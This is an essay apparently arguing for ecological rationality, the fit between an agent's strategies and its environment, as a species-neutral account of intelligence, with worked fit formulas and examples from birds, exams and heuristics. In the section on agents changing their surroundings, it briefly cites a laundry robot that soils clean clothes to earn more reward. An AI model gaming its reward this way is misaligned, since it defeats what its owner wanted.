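# Ecological rationality as an account of intelligence: comparing people, animals and machines across environments

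## Human-centred accounts of intelligence and the origins of ecological rationality

Ecological rationality is how well an agent's strategies are adapted to the environment where it uses them. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. A strategy is any procedure the agent has for reaching a decision, and the environment includes other agents. Psychologists developed ecological rationality in the 1990s as a theory of good decisions. It can also serve as a theory of intelligence, in which an agent is intelligent if its strategies suit the environments where it has to act.

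Baseball players catch a fly ball by watching it and adjusting their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This brings them to the ball without their having to work out where it will land from its speed, angle and spin and the wind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Gregory Wheeler notes that some animals appear to intercept prey in the same way. The pilots who landed a crippled airliner in the Hudson River used the same rule deliberately, to infer that they could not reach a runway. The rule suits an agent that can keep the object in view and move towards it, but it would be useless to a player who had to stand still and point at the landing spot. Whether it is a good rule therefore depends on the task and the surroundings as much as on the player.

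Most accounts of intelligence start from human abilities instead.

### The human yardstick

Psychologists have usually given people tests and explained differences in their scores by differences in underlying capacities, though they disagree about what the scores measure. Coelho Mollo (2022) points out in *Intelligent Behaviour* that the tests often include verbal and mathematical tasks, which rule out any animal that uses no external symbols. According to Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, elite groups of white men were the model of human intelligence before humans became the measure of animal minds.

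Researchers who study animals used humans as the measure openly when they compared a species' performance with that of a human infant or child, and less openly when they chose tasks that favour human strengths. Both practices rank species by their nearness to humans, and the habit is hard to avoid. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that people impose a human model on other species, yet they too describe African grey parrots as having the smarts of a human child. One of their own examples suggests a better comparison. California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies, which hides their scent from the snakes and strikes people as clever. The same squirrel freezes in front of a car, which strikes people as stupid. Freezing is an old defence against predators that detect movement, and it usually keeps the squirrel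 alive, but it fails against cars.

The computer pioneer Alan Turing introduced the human standard to artificial intelligence in 1950. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the test as the field's primary benchmark ever since. Later goals still measured machines against humans but no longer required them to pass as human. Herbert Simon, an economist who presented work at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, forecast in 1965 that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, according to the introduction to a 2010 reprint of Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Talk of "human-level" AI and many current definitions of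 general AI also use humans as the reference point. This approach often relies on what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model, the assumption that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent, with humans as the textbook case of general intelligence.

A test or definition of this kind is a human-centred account of intelligence because it uses human abilities, scores or mechanisms as the standard for every agent. Coelho Mollo objects that such an account restricts intelligence, without argument, to the abilities, needs and surroundings of one species. It also leaves biologists and engineers without a notion that covers what they study, except by comparison with a standard that may have little to do with it. Desmond and Haslam go further and conclude that intelligence is only a label for a mixture of traits that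 helped human ancestors survive, so looking for it elsewhere is a mistake. That conclusion follows only if no neutral definition is available. The ecological account is an attempt to supply one, and it draws on an argument about rational decisions.

### Rationality as consistency

For much of the twentieth century the leading theory of rational choice was a theory of consistency. Its central result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered an agent choosing between prospects, that is, lists of possible consequences with a probability attached to each. They placed three conditions on the agent's preferences:

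- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R (transitivity).
- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, mixing each with the same third prospect at the same odds does not reverse the preference.

An agent that meets all three conditions behaves as if it gave each consequence *x* a number *u(x)*, its utility, and chose the prospect with the highest expected utility:

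$$V(P)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

If utility is money in euros, an even chance of losing 10 or winning 20 has an expected utility of 5. A two-thirds chance of losing 10 and a one-third chance of winning 20 has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should take the even chance.

The standard argument that people's preferences should meet these conditions is the money pump, which Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford set out in their part of Chater, Felin and colleagues' *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (2017). Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. Starting with coffee, this person will pay a small fee to swap it for milk, another to swap the milk for tea, and a third to swap the tea for coffee. The person now has the original drink and less money, and a trader can repeat the trades until the money is gone.

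The argument is sound, but consistency is an internal standard. Chater and Oaksford stress that utility, as modern economists use the term, only ranks an agent's own preferences and does not measure success at any outside task. A castaway who reliably preferred seawater to fresh water would die from drinking it, despite satisfying all three conditions. They contrast this internal standard with functional explanation, in which a theorist specifies an external task, such as seeing or foraging, and asks how well the agent performs it.

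Conversely, an animal can forage well while making choices that look inconsistent. Its present options may carry information about what food will soon appear or disappear, and Wheeler cites work showing that an animal in this position can maximise its food intake by choosing in ways that break transitivity over time. An observer who scored choices for consistency would give this better forager a lower score, even though it does not strictly violate the consistency conditions, which apply to preferences held at a single moment.

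It is unclear how much inconsistency harms people in practice. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) recounts that he and two colleagues found more than a hundred studies reporting intransitive preferences, but no evidence in them that anyone had become a money pump. This absence of evidence, reported by a party to the dispute, cannot show that inconsistency is harmless, but it does suggest that the money pump is a poor guide to where people actually lose out.

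### Simon's two blades

Simon objected that no real agent could carry out the theory of consistent choice. To choose a chess move by the full calculation of game theory, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon wanted a notion of rationality for agents with the information and computing power "actually possessed by organisms, including man", and he called it bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, in which the agent sets a level that is good enough, looks through the options, and takes the first one that reaches it. As the phrase "organisms, including man" shows, Simon framed the problem as one for organisms in general, not only for humans.

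In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon said that one could start from either the organism or its environment. He chose the organism and promised a sequel on the environment. At this stage he still wrote of people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize", as though the simple method were a poor substitute. He later gave the environment equal weight. In a 1990 passage that Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) quote in *Bounding rationality to the world*, he wrote that human rational behaviour is shaped by a pair of scissors, with the structure of the agent's tasks as one blade and the agent's computational abilities as the other. Someone who examines only one blade will not understand how scissors cut. Similarly, the gaze rule looks like a crude shortcut until one considers how a moving ball appears to someone running towards it.

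Simon warned that part of the "environment" may lie inside the body, because an animal's top speed limits what it can do just as firmly as a wall does. Where to draw the line between environment and mind depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

Todd and Gigerenzer distinguish three meanings that bounded rationality soon acquired. Many economists took it to mean optimisation under constraints. On this reading, a used-car buyer stops looking at the exact point where further search would cost more than it would bring in. To find that point, the buyer would need to know what further search would turn up, what it would cost and which opportunities would be lost in the meantime, which may demand more knowledge than the original theory did. Many psychologists took bounded rationality to mean the errors that a limited mind makes. Todd and Gigerenzer defend a third reading, in which the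 limits of the mind and the structure of the environment fit together, so that a simple procedure can succeed by relying on regularities in the world.

### The dispute over biases

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did the most to establish the view of bounded rationality as error. From the early 1970s they gave people short written problems and compared their answers with those of probability theory. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab causes an accident at night, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that it was Blue. When asked how likely it was that the cab was Blue, people most often answered 80%. Probability theory gives about 41%. Out of 100 such cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones and 17 of the 85 Green ones "Blue", so only 12 of those 29 reports would be correct. Tversky and Kahneman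 concluded that people neglect the base rate, which here is the share of each colour in the city.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems describes a woman named Linda in terms that suggest she is a feminist. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman traced such errors to heuristics, decision procedures that ignore part of the available information. They granted that heuristics usually work well, but their experiments concentrated on the failures. Their research programme, known as heuristics and biases, kept consistency as the standard and treated departures from it as faults in people's reasoning.

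Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC group (the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin) replied that nobody can judge whether a strategy is rational without examining the environment in which the agent uses it. Wheeler gives the example of a bird, which does better to pick insects off leaves than to chase them through the air when many are on the plants and few are in flight. In other surroundings the reverse may hold. Gigerenzer adopted the name "ecological rationality" because economists and bias researchers had each taken over "bounded rationality" for their own purposes.

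The reply drew on experiments. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked about Linda in terms of frequencies (of 100 people like her, how many are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers?), the share of people making the error fell from 77% to 27%. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, participants read a description of a man and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. The instructions said the description had been drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but the experimenters had made it up. When Gigerenzer and colleagues let participants draw the descriptions from a real urn, base-rate neglect largely disappeared. Todd and Gigerenzer report that overconfidence also vanishes when researchers draw their quiz questions at random from a real environment instead of selecting them, and a later review of more than a hundred studies supported this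 result.

Gigerenzer points out that a 1967 review of 110 earlier studies had concluded that statistics gives a good first approximation to how people make inferences. Those studies typically used physical devices and let people learn from experience. In one experiment, which Tversky himself ran as a doctoral student, each participant had 1,000 trials. The later problems took minutes and offered no chance to learn. The two bodies of work therefore put people in different environments, so it is not very surprising that people did well in the first and badly in the second.

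The errors are still real. More than a quarter of people still went wrong about Linda after the rewording, and people do face questions about single cases in awkward terms in everyday life. Of the 1,000 gynaecologists Gigerenzer taught, about 80% could not at first work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After an hour's training with more intuitive representations of the numbers, almost all of them could. The ecological account explains why the training worked, but before it, those who could not do the calculation were misreading a result that mattered to their patients.

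Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, defending their norms, dismissing Gigerenzer's position as "normative agnosticism", and maintaining that the dispute was largely about words. Some philosophers have also tried to reconcile the two sides, suggesting that one sees human rationality as a glass half empty and the other as a glass half full. Gigerenzer rightly rejects this reconciliation. Both sides could agree on how often people give each answer and still disagree about which answers count as good reasoning, because one side judges them against probability theory and the other by success in the world.

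The ecological standard retains logic and probability, but Gigerenzer regards it as broader because it also covers the conditions under which formal methods work. Bayes' rule, the formula behind the 41% in the cab problem, does well when the world is stable enough for past frequencies to remain a guide, but it can mislead badly after a sudden change. The standard does not excuse whatever an agent does, because the investigator must state a goal and an environment and then measure how well the strategy does, and many strategies will do badly.

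### From rational decisions to intelligent agents

Rationality, as used here, is a standard for decisions, while intelligence is an ability that agents have to varying degrees, although researchers often conflate the two. Coelho Mollo shows how a system can have one without the other. He characterises an intelligent system as one whose behaviour is appropriate often enough across varied circumstances, adjusts to new ones, serves the system's goals and changes with experience. The chess program Deep Blue chose winning moves rationally but could do nothing else, so it was not intelligent by this description.

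Coelho Mollo adds that one can assess such behaviour only in light of the system's needs, goals, body and surroundings. The ecological account makes this dependence part of the definition of intelligence. It also extends the idea of fit from the single decision to the agent and its whole set of strategies, as Mirta Galesic proposed in 2021. A fielder who uses the gaze rule to catch a fly ball has decided well for that field and that purpose. The fielder's intelligence depends on what other strategies he or she has, and on the environments in which those strategies work.

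## Intelligence as fit between an agent and its environment

In March 2021 the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico, invited fifteen speakers to explain what they took intelligence to be. The psychologist Mirta Galesic called her talk "Intelligence Needs (At Least) Two Blades", an allusion to Simon's scissors. According to Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Galesic proposed ecological rationality as a better model of intelligence than the human case. On this view intelligence is a kind of fit between an agent and its environment, and researchers can study it in three steps:

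- Describe the strategies that agents use.
- Describe environments along the dimensions that could matter. Some concern the task, such as its predictability, risk and complexity. Others are social, such as whether information passes between agents and whether the others cooperate or compete.
- Apply a measure of fit to find out which strategies suit which environments.

Galesic's example is the balance between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). Galesic would have researchers test many balances in many environments and record how each one does, instead of asking which balance is optimal, as they often do. Halina's *Kinds of Intelligence* describes work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues that shows why this is sensible. Adults are less willing than children to adopt an unfamiliar hypothesis, even when the evidence supports it.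 Children therefore do better than adults on problems with an unfamiliar solution, while adults avoid many mistakes when the familiar answer is right. Which group has the better balance depends on the problems they face.

### The argument for the proposal

Galesic's case for the proposal runs as follows:

1. Definitions of intelligence are imprecise and conflict with one another.
2. They often take human intelligence as the basis for understanding intelligence in general.
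3. Some animals beat people on tests of rational decision-making without being more intelligent than people.
4. Researchers therefore need a notion of intelligence that relates an agent to its environment.

Definitions of intelligence conflict. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 by 2007, and researchers keep proposing new ones. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases intelligence on a property of analogy. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, bases it on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) calls for a definition that accounts for physical costs such as time and energy.

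However, the definitions differ less than their number suggests. Coelho Mollo finds that many of them mention at least one, and often several, of four features: generality, flexibility, the pursuit of goals, and learning from experience. Chen cites a survey in which AI researchers and engineers judged nine definitions. The most popular, which 56% agreed with, was AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a capacity to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

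Conflict among definitions is also a weak reason to prefer Galesic's, since one more definition adds to the conflict. The conflict may mean that one word covers several concepts. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose method Chen follows, concluded that people disputing the meaning of "probability" had confused two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, which no single definition could cover.

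Some definitions of intelligence use humans as the standard. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) counts behaviour as intelligent if an observer can identify it with that of a human, the nearest highly intelligent specimen, and concedes that the result is entirely subjective. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without mentioning any species. Even the psychologist David Wechsler's definition of human intelligence included the capacity to deal effectively with one's environment.

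A Santa Fe Institute podcast points out that people's scores on intelligence tests correlate with some general reasoning skills, but that we can't assume the same of non-humans. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* suggests a reason. Human babies start with very similar abilities, so an adult who solves problems well has probably learned well. An agent that starts with different abilities may solve the same problems without having learned anything.

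Galesic gives the example of a bird that does better than humans on a version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. A defender of the human standard can accept this result. Pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic, and people usually conclude that arithmetic is a poor test of intelligence, without changing their concept of intelligence. The premise that the bird is no cleverer than a person overall also requires an overall scale of intelligence, which Galesic's own view puts in doubt. Gopnik denies that such a scale exists. In *Transmission Versus Truth*, a Santa Fe Institute lecture, she argues that there is no general intelligence, but several intelligences, each with its own trade-offs.

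Together, the premises support a notion of intelligence that favours no species. Such a notion need not define intelligence as a relation between agent and environment, because Chen's predictive definition favours no species either. A relational definition needs Halina's further premise that cognitive abilities involve trade-offs, so more of an ability is not always better. A patient known as AJ, the first person diagnosed with highly superior autobiographical memory, could remember every day of her life going back decades and found it exhausting. People with this condition tend to think obsessively and have trouble attending to the present. Ordinary forgetting helps people to generalise, so whether a longer memory is an advantage depends on what a person has to do.

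Halina follows the psychologist Robert Sternberg in treating intelligence as an interaction between an organism and its environment. With trade-offs added, Galesic's argument is a good reason to study agents in relation to their environments. It is a weaker reason to equate intelligence with fit, and whether researchers should do so depends on what fit is.

### A measure of fit

Millhouse and colleagues report no formula for fit, but the idea is easy to make exact. Let *A* be an agent, *E* an environment, and *G* a goal that assigns a number to each outcome. The environment presents situation *s* with probability *p(s)*, the agent responds with the action *A(s)*, and the goal determines the payoff. The agent's expected payoff is

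$$V(A,E,G)=\sum_s p(s)\,G\big(s,A(s)\big)$$

Payoffs come in different units, such as insects caught or exam marks. To make them comparable, fit places the expected payoff between two reference points. The lower one, *V₀*, is the chance baseline: what an agent with the same body would get by choosing its actions at random. The upper one, *V\**, is the best result that anyone knows of for an agent with that body. Then

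$$F(A,E,G)=\frac{V(A,E,G)-V_0(E,G)}{V^{*}(E,G)-V_0(E,G)}$$

A fit of 0 means the agent performs at chance, and a fit of 1 means it equals the best known result. An agent that does worse than chance has a negative fit. The body counts here as part of the environment, as Simon suggested it could.

Suppose a bird always picks insects off leaves, in a wood where it could also catch them in the air. In May, the leaves yield 12 insects an hour and the air yields 4, so a bird that chose between them at random would average 8. The best-performing bird known switches between the two according to where the insects are, and averages 14. In August, many insects have taken to the air, so the leaves yield 5 an hour and the air yields 11. Random choice still gives 8, and the bird that switches gets 12. Now suppose it is May again, but the goal is to avoid hawks, which ambush birds among the leaves. The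 bird that feeds from leaves goes 89 hours in 100 without an attack, compared with 95 for a bird that feeds in the air and 98 for the best-performing bird known.

| Environment and goal | Leaf-feeder | Chance | Best known | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, insects per hour | 12 | 8 | 14 | 0.67 |
| August, insects per hour | 5 | 8 | 12 | −0.75 |
| May, hours in 100 without an attack | 89 | 92 | 98 | −0.50 |

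The bird behaves the same way in every row, but its fit changes sign when the season changes, and again when the goal changes. A claim about fit that omits the environment or the goal is therefore incomplete.

A fit of 1 is always provisional because the upper reference point is the best known result, not the best possible one. If someone observed a bird that caught 16 insects an hour in May, the leaf-feeder's fit for that month would drop from 0.67 to 0.5, even though the leaf-feeder had not changed. Humans can also become the standard again wherever the best known result is theirs, but only until another agent does better.

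Fit is undefined where no strategy beats chance, as in guessing the next number on a fair roulette wheel, because the formula then divides by zero. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) discusses gamblers who believe that a number is "overdue" because it has not come up for a while. Their belief is false, but they guess correctly as often as anyone else because all guesses are equally good. Fit depends on how well a belief serves the stated goal, whether or not the belief is true, so an investigator who cares about truth has to make true belief the goal.

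The investigator also has to fix the goal and the environment before looking at the results. *The roots of rationality* warns that without clear constraints, one could explain everything as optimal in some form. An investigator who chose the goal afterwards could score the leaf-feeder in August on the number of leaves it visits and conclude that it performs very well.

### Hard cases

A thermostat is a useful test case because it is very simple and does its job well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that one can treat a thermostat as if it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees and thought that closing a switch would bring this about. In a room with a working heater, its fit for that goal is close to 1. If high fit in one environment were enough for intelligence, the thermostat would count as highly intelligent. If it is wired to an air conditioner instead, it responds to a cold room by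 cooling it further, so its fit falls below zero and stays there.

If the goal is survival and reproduction, a cockroach that feeds, hides and breeds in a restaurant kitchen also has a high fit with that environment. Chen raises a similar objection using other organisms. Some viruses infect hosts of several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals) survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders use different movements to catch different prey. People usually think all of them have little or no intelligence.

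The chance baseline excludes the tardigrade and the virus from this list. A tardigrade survives freezing because of its body and would survive just as well if it chose its movements at random, so its hardiness adds nothing to its fit. A virus chooses nothing, so it has no strategy to score. The cockroach and the spider are harder cases, because each does better than the same body would if it acted at random. Chen's verdict on the spider looks doubtful, since a human hunter who chose a method to suit the prey would seem intelligent. The verdict on the cockroach depends largely on what it does when the kitchen changes. If it runs for the same crack after someone has filled it in, its earlier success owed a good deal to the kitchen.

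A single lucky run does not raise an agent's fit, because fit is calculated from the expected payoff. Someone who calls ten coin tosses correctly still has an expected score of five. Fridland (2015), in *Learning Our Way to Intelligence*, gives a trickier example, a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam and answers "c" to every question. Suppose the exam has 100 questions with four options each, and "c" is right 40 times. Random guessing would get 25 right on average, so this student has a fit of 0.2, while a student who studied and gets 70 right has a fit of 0.6.

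Fridland argues that answering "c" is not intelligent even when "c" is correct, because the student would have given that answer anyway. She proposes the counterfactual condition that an intelligent agent would not produce a behaviour in a context where it was inappropriate. We can test this by changing the environment and measuring fit again. If the examiners shuffle the options at random, the student who always answers "c" falls to a score of 25 and a fit of 0, while the one who studied stays at a fit of 0.6. But if examiners do favour "c", and the student has noticed this and would switch to "b" if they began to favour that instead, the strategy meets Fridland's condition.

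A gifted mathematician in a prison camp is no less gifted for being there, however well or badly they fit the camp. If the guards hand out the same ration regardless of what the prisoners do, no strategy beats chance, and the mathematician's fit is undefined rather than low. If rations depend on cunning and the mathematician gets the least, their fit for that goal in that camp is low. Coelho Mollo meets an extreme version of this problem in people with locked-in syndrome, who cannot act because they are almost completely paralysed. His account relies on behaviour, so for these people he allows other evidence, such as whether they belong to a type that typically behaves intelligently and whether they still have dispositions they cannot show. Calling the mathematician gifted is likewise a claim about other environments, so an agent's intelligence cannot consist only of its fit with its present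 environment.

Agents also change their surroundings, and Wang's definition, as Chen reports it, counts this as adaptation too. A cook who moves the knives and pans within reach will work faster afterwards, and it would be strange to credit the improvement to the kitchen alone. The fairest rule is to start scoring the cook in the original kitchen and treat the rearrangement as one of the cook's actions, so that the hour spent moving things counts against the cook. Scoring the cook only in the new kitchen would leave out that hour, along with the trouble caused to a colleague who knew where everything used to be.

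Chen describes a laundry robot that changes its surroundings in a less welcome way. It receives an internal reward for cleaning dirty clothes, so it soils clean ones to wash them again. The robot may earn more reward than any robot before it, but it may also do worse at what its owner wanted than one that acted at random.

### Whose goal counts

As with the laundry robot, whether a honeybee's behavior counts as successful depends on which goal we judge it by. A bee that stings an intruder to defend the hive dies as a result. Boudry and colleagues explain that the bee shares 75% of its genes with its sisters, so its death can help those genes spread. Stinging is an excellent strategy if the goal is to spread the genes, but about the worst possible one if the goal is the bee's own survival.

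Boudry and colleagues accuse some defenders of ecological rationality of a "locus shift", by which they mean switching between these goals. Natural selection may have favoured minds that see causes where there are none, because missing a real cause was usually the more harmful mistake. This could explain superstition, but it would not make a superstitious person reasonable. Similarly, we don't praise people for having sophisticated immune systems, or credit cicadas with discovering prime numbers because some emerge every 17 years, which makes it hard for predators with shorter cycles to synchronise with them. Boudry and colleagues are concerned with whether beliefs are rational, but their warning also applies to intelligence. If a behaviour serves only the spread of genes, a high fit shows that evolution has produced a good design, but the individual may deserve no credit for it.

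The two kinds of goal should not be separated completely. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West distinguish evolutionary rationality from normative rationality and assign slow, deliberate thinking mainly to the latter. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2001) ask how deliberate thinking could then be an adaptation. Unless the ability to pursue one's own goals is a by-product of something else, it must have helped genes spread often enough for selection to preserve it.

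A tester can also impose a goal that the agent does not have. In Chen's example, a person and an AI system play the same puzzle game. The system's designers built it to maximise its score, while the person may give up points to enjoy the game more. Comparing their scores measures the person against a goal that only the system is fully pursuing.

The right goal to consider depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to know why bees sting needs the goal of spreading genes, and an engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat works needs the designer's goal. For judging an agent's intelligence, the best candidate is a goal that the agent itself pursues, because people credit intelligence to the agent. Coelho Mollo's account likewise judges behaviour in light of goals that the system "plausibly possesses".

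This raises the question of when a system has a goal at all. Bennett gives a helpful answer in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal seeks food in many different ways, each set off by different sensory inputs. A purely physiological description is unlikely to reveal anything that is common to these behaviours but absent from behaviours unrelated to food. Attributing the goal of getting food to the animal groups these behaviours together and lets an observer predict what it will do next. A thermostat has one switch and one way of using it, and the physical description already covers everything it does. It therefore has no goal in the sense that matters here, and its high fit should be credited to its designer.

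### Adaptation without intelligence

Even when the goal is settled, the most serious objection to the ecological account is that fit amounts to adaptation, and an agent can be well adapted without being intelligent. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of one of his books, gives the example of computers, which carry out complex calculations without understanding arithmetic. At the Santa Fe workshop, Dennett pointed to insect larvae that are competent at tasks whose purpose they do not grasp. He would reserve "intelligence" for the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". To show this capacity, an agent has to choose wisely among many heuristics rather than just use one good one.

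Comprehension is a demanding standard that people often fail to meet. Boudry and colleagues note that most baseball fielders do not know that they use the gaze rule. Players do very badly when they have to stand still and predict where the ball will land. This is also a problem for Chen's definition, because the same players catch well without being able to predict the landing point. Another speaker at the workshop, David Krakauer, had studied people who solve Rubik's cubes in competitions. They memorise complicated rules, many of them invented by other members of the community, and practise until the moves are automatic. Krakauer treats acquiring such rules as central to intelligence, and he is willing to call a system intelligent if it is competent in a narrow domain. He argues that this lets researchers understand each species' problem-solving in its own terms.

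In a talk published by Big Think, Dennett described comprehension as an effect of many competences and denied that it is an independent source of them. If he is right, a person differs from a larva in the number of competences each has and in how those competences work together, and an ecological account can describe both. The objection then applies only to the simplest form of the account, in which high fit in a single environment is enough for intelligence.

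Coelho Mollo raises a different objection, based on what a concept of intelligence should do. He thinks it should not favour any species, origin (biological or artificial) or mechanism. It should also respect how scientists use the word and help explain things that related concepts do not. Treating intelligence as fit is neutral in these ways, but it adds little explanation. If every well-adapted system is intelligent, then so are bacteria, fungi and plants, and calling them intelligent adds nothing to calling them well adapted.

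Coelho Mollo therefore sets a threshold. To count as intelligent, a system must often enough show all four features that definitions tend to share: generality, flexibility, the pursuit of goals, and learning from experience. He leaves "often enough" vague on purpose, and would set the threshold where it is most useful to researchers. He does not rule out bacteria in advance, because whether they pass is an empirical question. A single value of fit cannot capture flexibility or learning, because both concern how behaviour changes.

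Chen assesses adaptation to the environment as one of six candidates for a universal definition of intelligence, using four criteria taken from Carnap: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Adaptation scores well on simplicity and has wide support among experts. Its main fault is that it is too broad, as the examples of viruses and tardigrades were meant to show. Chen also argues that "adaptation" means a survival advantage in animals but success on a widening range of tasks in machines, and that it neglects planning because it concerns the present environment. Chen's final objection is that adaptation is a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Birds, for instance, migrate successfully partly because of an inherited programme.

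Stating the goal removes the ambiguity between animals and machines. The complaint about planning also fails if the investigator measures benefits over a long enough period. Halina describes Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird that stores thousands of seeds for the winter. In autumn it spends hours hiding food that it could be eating, and it benefits from this only over the whole year. Chen's point about inherited programmes is harder to answer, because a bird that planned for the winter and a bird that stored seeds by instinct would fit their environment equally well if they stored and recovered the same number.

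One reply is that intelligence requires flexibility. If the two birds moved to a place where stored seeds rotted, the one that plans might stop storing them, while the one with a fixed instinct would carry on. The change in behaviour must also help the agent reach its goal. Fridland gives the example of a driver who stops in the middle of the road to dance the mambo, which is flexible but not intelligent.

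Flexibility is also harder to judge than it looks. The standard example of inflexible behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of a burrow, and checks inside before pulling the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the edge and checks again. In one often-repeated account, it did so forty times. Halina reports that the evidence for this story is poor. In other experiments, wasps eventually changed their behaviour, sometimes after only a few trials, and the repeated checks may serve a purpose. The flexibility requirement is sound, but one anecdote is not enough to show that a species fails it.

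A second reply, already present in Legg and Hutter's definition, is to require success in a wide range of environments. This excludes the thermostat, but investigators must then decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each. An agent might still pass by inheriting one fixed response for each environment in the range. Fridland doubts that this would work for long in nature, where conditions change by degrees. A bird looking for a worm may find it half hidden, under water or in another bird's beak, and an on/off response cannot deal with all of these cases. Fixed responses achieve less as the range of environments becomes wider and more finely graded.

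The third reply is to make learning the criterion. Fridland defines learning as a process in which experience or reasoning changes an agent's behaviour, mental processing or representations in ways that help it reach its goals. She argues that flexibility matters for intelligence only because learning requires it. Wang expresses a similar idea as a graph of a system's problem-solving ability against time, where the slope is the system's intelligence. An instinctive system has a horizontal line, so it has no intelligence by this measure, however great its ability. If the same idea is applied to fit, intelligence is the rate at which an agent's fit with its environment improves with experience. This distinguishes a bird that learned to store seeds from one that does so by instinct.

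If the slope is taken literally as a measure of intelligence, an expert with nothing left to learn scores zero, while a beginner may score high. Chen makes a similar objection to definitions based on learning efficiency. Children learn better than adults in many respects, so these definitions imply that intelligence declines as people grow up. Fridland accepts that an all-knowing God, having nothing to learn, would not be intelligent on her criterion, but few people will want to say the same of a chess master.

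The learning criterion works better if the investigator changes the environment and watches whether fit recovers. The chess master may have stopped improving at chess but will soon improve at an unfamiliar variant. The leaf-feeding bird, with a fit of 0.67 in May, stays at −0.75 all August. Another leaf-feeder might start August with the same poor fit but switch within a few days to feeding in the air, catching 11 insects an hour and raising its fit to 0.75. The two birds were equally well adapted to the wood in May, but only the one that recovers shows intelligence in the sense that these replies require. It can recover only if it has at least two ways of feeding and some means of choosing between them.

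## The toolbox of heuristics and the choice among its tools

In research on ecological rationality, a toolbox is a set of strategies together with a way of choosing among them. Most of the strategies described so far are heuristics, and researchers try to specify each one exactly enough for a computer to run it.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes a heuristic as having three parts. The search rule sets where the agent looks for information and in what order, the stopping rule sets when it stops looking, and the decision rule sets how it uses what it has found to choose. Simon's satisficing has a very simple version of each. Someone looking for a flat views them as they come on the market, stops at the first that is good enough, and takes it. Someone who always views ten flats and then takes the best is using a different heuristic,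 with the same search rule but different stopping and decision rules.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for deciding which of two options scores higher on something the agent cannot look up. Suppose someone must say which of two towns has more inhabitants without knowing their populations. They can find out whether each town is a regional capital and whether it has a first-division football team, a university and an intercity station. Each of these facts is a cue, an observable feature that helps them infer something they cannot observe directly.

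The person first needs to know how far to trust each cue. They take the pairs of towns whose populations they already know and keep those in which one town has the feature and the other lacks it. If the town with the feature is the larger one in *R* of these pairs and the smaller one in *W* of them, the validity of the cue is

$$v=\frac{R}{R+W}$$

Pairs in which both towns have the feature, or neither does, do not count. A cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figures below are invented.

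| Cue | Right (*R*) | Wrong (*W*) | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | no | no |
| Football team | 34 | 6 | 0.85 | yes | no |
| University | 45 | 15 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Intercity station | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | no | yes |

A person using take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid. Neither town is a regional capital, so that cue does not discriminate and the person moves on to the next. Town A has a football team and Town B does not, so the person stops and answers that A is larger. They never look up the university or the station, both of which favour B. If none of the four cues had discriminated, they would have guessed.

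Weaker cues favoring B would not have changed the choice, however many there were. Ignoring them can reduce accuracy or sometimes improve it, depending on how predictable the environment is.

Ordering the cues by validity is itself a shortcut. The table gives the football cue's validity over all pairs, but take-the-best uses that cue only when the capital cue fails to discriminate, and it may be more or less reliable for those pairs. Ordering by validity therefore does not always give the most accurate order. Finding that order might require comparing 24 orders for four cues and more than 3.6 million for ten. A person using take-the-best avoids this work by assessing each cue separately.

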